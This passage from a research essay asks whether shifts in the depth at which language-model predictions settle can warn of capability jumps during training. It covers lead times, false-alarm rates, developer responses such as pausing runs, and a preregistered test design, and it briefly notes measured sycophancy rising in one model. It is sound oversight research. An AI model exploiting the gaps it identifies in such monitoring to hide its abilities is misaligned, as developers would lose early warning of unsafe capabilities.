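Howe's warnings were longer in runs that took longer to reach the jump. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the jump, but across 80 runs the alarm came at a fairly constant point, about 84 per cent of the way to the jump. This pattern also held in five new runs at a learning rate Howe had not tried before. If the same fraction applied to a large model that gained an ability on day 80 of its training, the alarm would come on day 67, leaving enough time to run tests and decide whether to continue. But Howe has no confirmed explanation for the fraction, so it could be quite different for other abilities.

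A change in the training data can leave much less time for a warning. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measured, at many checkpoints, how far models defer to users. In OLMo-3 7B, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when data containing instructions was added. An internal signal might not give useful warning of such a rise, but developers hardly need one because they know when they will change the data.

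### From small models to the strongest ones

There is some evidence that the order of events carries over between models. Howe found that the previous-token head appeared before the ability in three public model families, Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2. For example, an OLMo-2 model had the head at 1 billion training tokens but could not yet copy. It could copy by the next checkpoint, at 21 billion. Billa reports that RankMe behaved very similarly in Pythia 160M and 2.8B through nearly all of training.

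However, induction is one of the first things a language model learns, and developers worry most about abilities that appear last. Howe acknowledges that nobody knows the internal precursors of most of these. Developers also usually train a frontier model only once, so they have no runs with other seeds to calibrate against and no comparison runs in which the ability cannot appear. Howe suggests creating such comparison runs by withholding the data that an ability depends on. This is easy with small models, but at full size each run could cost about as much as the model itself. A normal range of depths measured in older models also may not apply to newer residual designs. This premise has the least support of the five.

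### Abilities that depth would miss

A model can gain an ability by writing more before it answers, while still forming its prediction for each token at the same depth. Suppose a model has to find the combined effect of a list of reshufflings of five objects, and it writes down the arrangement after each one. Each reshuffling takes one small step, whether the list has 8 entries or 128. A model that learned to work reliably through 128 entries instead of 8 would have become much more capable without any change in depth per token.

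He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on problems of this kind. Models that wrote out the steps solved lists of every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased those steps before the answer. The paper also proves a general limit. If no computation with a fixed number of sequential steps can solve a problem, no training method can produce a transformer that keeps its full accuracy without the content of its written reasoning. On competition mathematics, where the limit is unknown, open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters lost 52 to 82 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers erased their reasoning.

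*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a matching positive result: with T written steps, a transformer with a constant number of layers can solve any problem that a logic circuit of size T can. Reasoning models could therefore make much of their progress without any change in per-token depth. Hu and colleagues found no such change in models trained on long chains of thought.

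Some gains of this kind might still affect depth. Chen and colleagues found that responses with a larger share of late-settling tokens were more often correct. But the relationship weakened when they lowered the settling threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. They also compared responses from the same finished model, not checkpoints before and after a gain. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved vision-language models mainly by changing their middle and late layers. Freezing the late layers during training removed the improvement. Changes in those layers could shift the depth at which predictions settle, but the experiments measured test scores, not settling depth.

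A developer could cover much of this gap by also recording, at each checkpoint, how much the model writes and how far its score falls when it has to answer immediately.

### Shifts that have nothing to do with ability

Measured depth can also change when no new ability is on the way, most simply because the team has changed lenses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that facts often appear in much earlier layers under the tuned lens. If a team switched to it halfway through a run, predictions would seem to settle in earlier layers from one checkpoint to the next.

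A new network design can have a similar effect. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines a chess-playing network that normalises the running sum after each addition, and the standard lens does not work on it directly. The researchers had to set the later layers' additions to zero, as the standard lens does, but keep those layers' normalisations. A depth measured in this network would not mean quite the same thing as one measured in Llama. The residual designs in DEPTHBENCH also produced different lens curves at the same model size.

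Training settings can also affect measurements of depth. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) compares two 170-million-parameter models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, one in 20,000 steps and the other in 200,000. A measure of how abruptly the final layer changes the hidden state was 1.93 in the first and 7.24 in the second. A developer who switched to smaller batches could therefore see the last layer appear to contribute more to predictions, even without more training data. Average depth can also shift because the mix of examples has changed.

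In experiments on grokking, Howe found that changes to the training method also caused false alarms. One measurement, which needed no information about the task, at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In new runs, it also gave a warning when the ability never appeared, because it had mostly been detecting the changes Howe had made.

### How many alarms would be real

Even a fairly good signal produces mostly false alarms if jumps are rare. Suppose a developer monitors many tasks at regular intervals, and 2 per cent of these task-and-interval pairs come just before a jump. The alarm goes off in 80 per cent of those pairs, and in 10 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 pairs, 200 precede a jump, and 160 of them set off the alarm. So do 980 of the remaining 9,800. The share of alarms that are real is

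$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.8}{0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.1} = \frac{160}{1{,}140} \approx 14\%.$$

The rates are invented, but they show how much depends on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| 5% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 1% | 160 | 98 | 62% |

The false-alarm rate would have to be about 1.6 per cent for half the alarms to be real. Howe's combined rule produced no false alarms in 33 runs where the ability could not appear, but a rule with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 9 per cent would still produce none in 33 such runs one time in twenty. Ruling out rates above 1.6 per cent with the same confidence would take about 180 runs without a false alarm.

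An alarm that is right 14 per cent of the time can still be useful, because that is seven times the base rate. In this example, a developer who closely tested only the flagged pairs would examine about one pair in nine and catch four fifths of the jumps. But most alarms would be false, so stopping a training run at every one would make no sense.

### Who could use the alarms

Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, makes the general case for this kind of monitoring. Tests on a finished model can find a problem only after training has produced it, whereas measurements during training might reveal the precursors of unsafe behaviour in time to prevent it. Kendiukhov calls this approach "during-training governance".

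Howe turns the idea into a procedure for one named ability. The developer identifies a circuit that forms before the ability, pairs it with an early behavioural sign, and records both frequently. The developer then does comparison training runs in which the ability can't appear, including some where the circuit is useful for another purpose. Finally, the developer sets the warning rule and rechecks it whenever a change in the training method could alter the timing.

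For closed models, only the developers could do this, because they hold the intermediate checkpoints. Outside researchers can develop the methods on open models such as OLMo, but they would need access during the training run to apply them to a frontier model.

After an alarm, the developer could start with steps that need few resources: saving checkpoints more often, repeating the measurement with a second lens, and testing the ability directly, both with ordinary prompts and after brief fine-tuning. If these tests confirmed the alarm, the developer could restrict internal use of the new checkpoints, postpone the data that seems to drive the ability, or pause the run until safeguards were ready. A developer can take these steps without a depth alarm, so the alarm would be useful only if it let the developer start earlier.

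### A decisive test

Some of the models for a first test already exist. Baherwani and colleagues used a set with ten Pythia runs at each size. This counters Howe's argument that public checkpoints cannot test forecasts for individual runs because suites such as Pythia offer only one run per configuration. Some of the smaller models never learned the repetition task, so the set also includes runs in which an alarm would be false. However, most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and the jumps happened between one checkpoint and the next. Researchers would therefore also need to train their own small models, using several seeds and saving checkpoints much more often. They should withhold the data that the ability depends on from some of these models, to create more runs without a jump.

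Researchers should run the same examples through every checkpoint. They would report separately on examples the model always answers correctly, those it learns to answer and those it never gets right. They would measure depth with the logit lens and with a tuned lens trained for each checkpoint, then repeat the logit-lens readings using the final checkpoint's unembedding. Barez and colleagues point out that lens readings are only correlational, so the researchers should also copy hidden states between runs and find the first layer at which this transfers the answer. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* already combines a lens with this kind of copying on a fixed set of stories, but not across pretraining checkpoints.

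The researchers should register their prediction before they look at the new runs. They should specify the ability, the measure, the size of shift that counts as a warning and the period in which the jump in ability should follow. They must also specify the direction of the shift, because depth can increase or decrease during training, and if they counted both as warnings, they would nearly always find one.

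De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, show how to score the alarms, using a different kind of failure. They tested whether probes could warn that a model was about to get stuck in a loop of repeated text. In one model, probes at every layer scored above 0.96 at separating the answers that failed from those that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as much of the text just before the loop as the probe at the worst layer.

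De Negri and colleagues test whether an alarm warns of a failure in advance or only detects it. They choose a false-alarm rate, set the threshold to give that rate on one dataset, and apply it unchanged to another. They then count how many first alarms come before the failure, and compare this with the count for random alarms, because some of those will come early by luck. The same method would work for capability jumps, with training steps in place of tokens.

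Forecasts based on depth would also have to beat simpler ones on the same runs, including those based on the training loss and on the probability of the correct answer. Forecasts based on fine-tuning are probably the hardest to beat, although how much warning they give varies. To predict a jump on tests of common sense and grammar, Snell and colleagues needed models trained with about half the compute at which the jump occurs, compared with a quarter for MMLU and GSM8K. They also forecast that Llama 2 models would begin to solve the difficult programming problems in the APPS benchmark at around 325 billion parameters, but couldn't check this because the largest Llama 2 has 70 billion.

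Fine-tuning can give false alarms too, because it may teach a model something it was not close to learning by itself. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a small fine-tuned add-on enabled Pythia-12B to produce at least 39 of 40 target writing systems at every checkpoint tested, including the earliest, at 2.1 billion training tokens, when prompting alone produced none. An internal measurement could therefore still help by showing which of the abilities that fine-tuning brings out are likely to appear without it.

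Depth would pass the test if both lenses and the copying experiment showed it shifting in the registered direction before the jump, in most runs that gained the ability and very few that did not. The shift would also have to give more warning than the simpler forecasts at the same false-alarm rate. If depth shifted only as the score rose, it might help explain the jump but would be no use as a warning.
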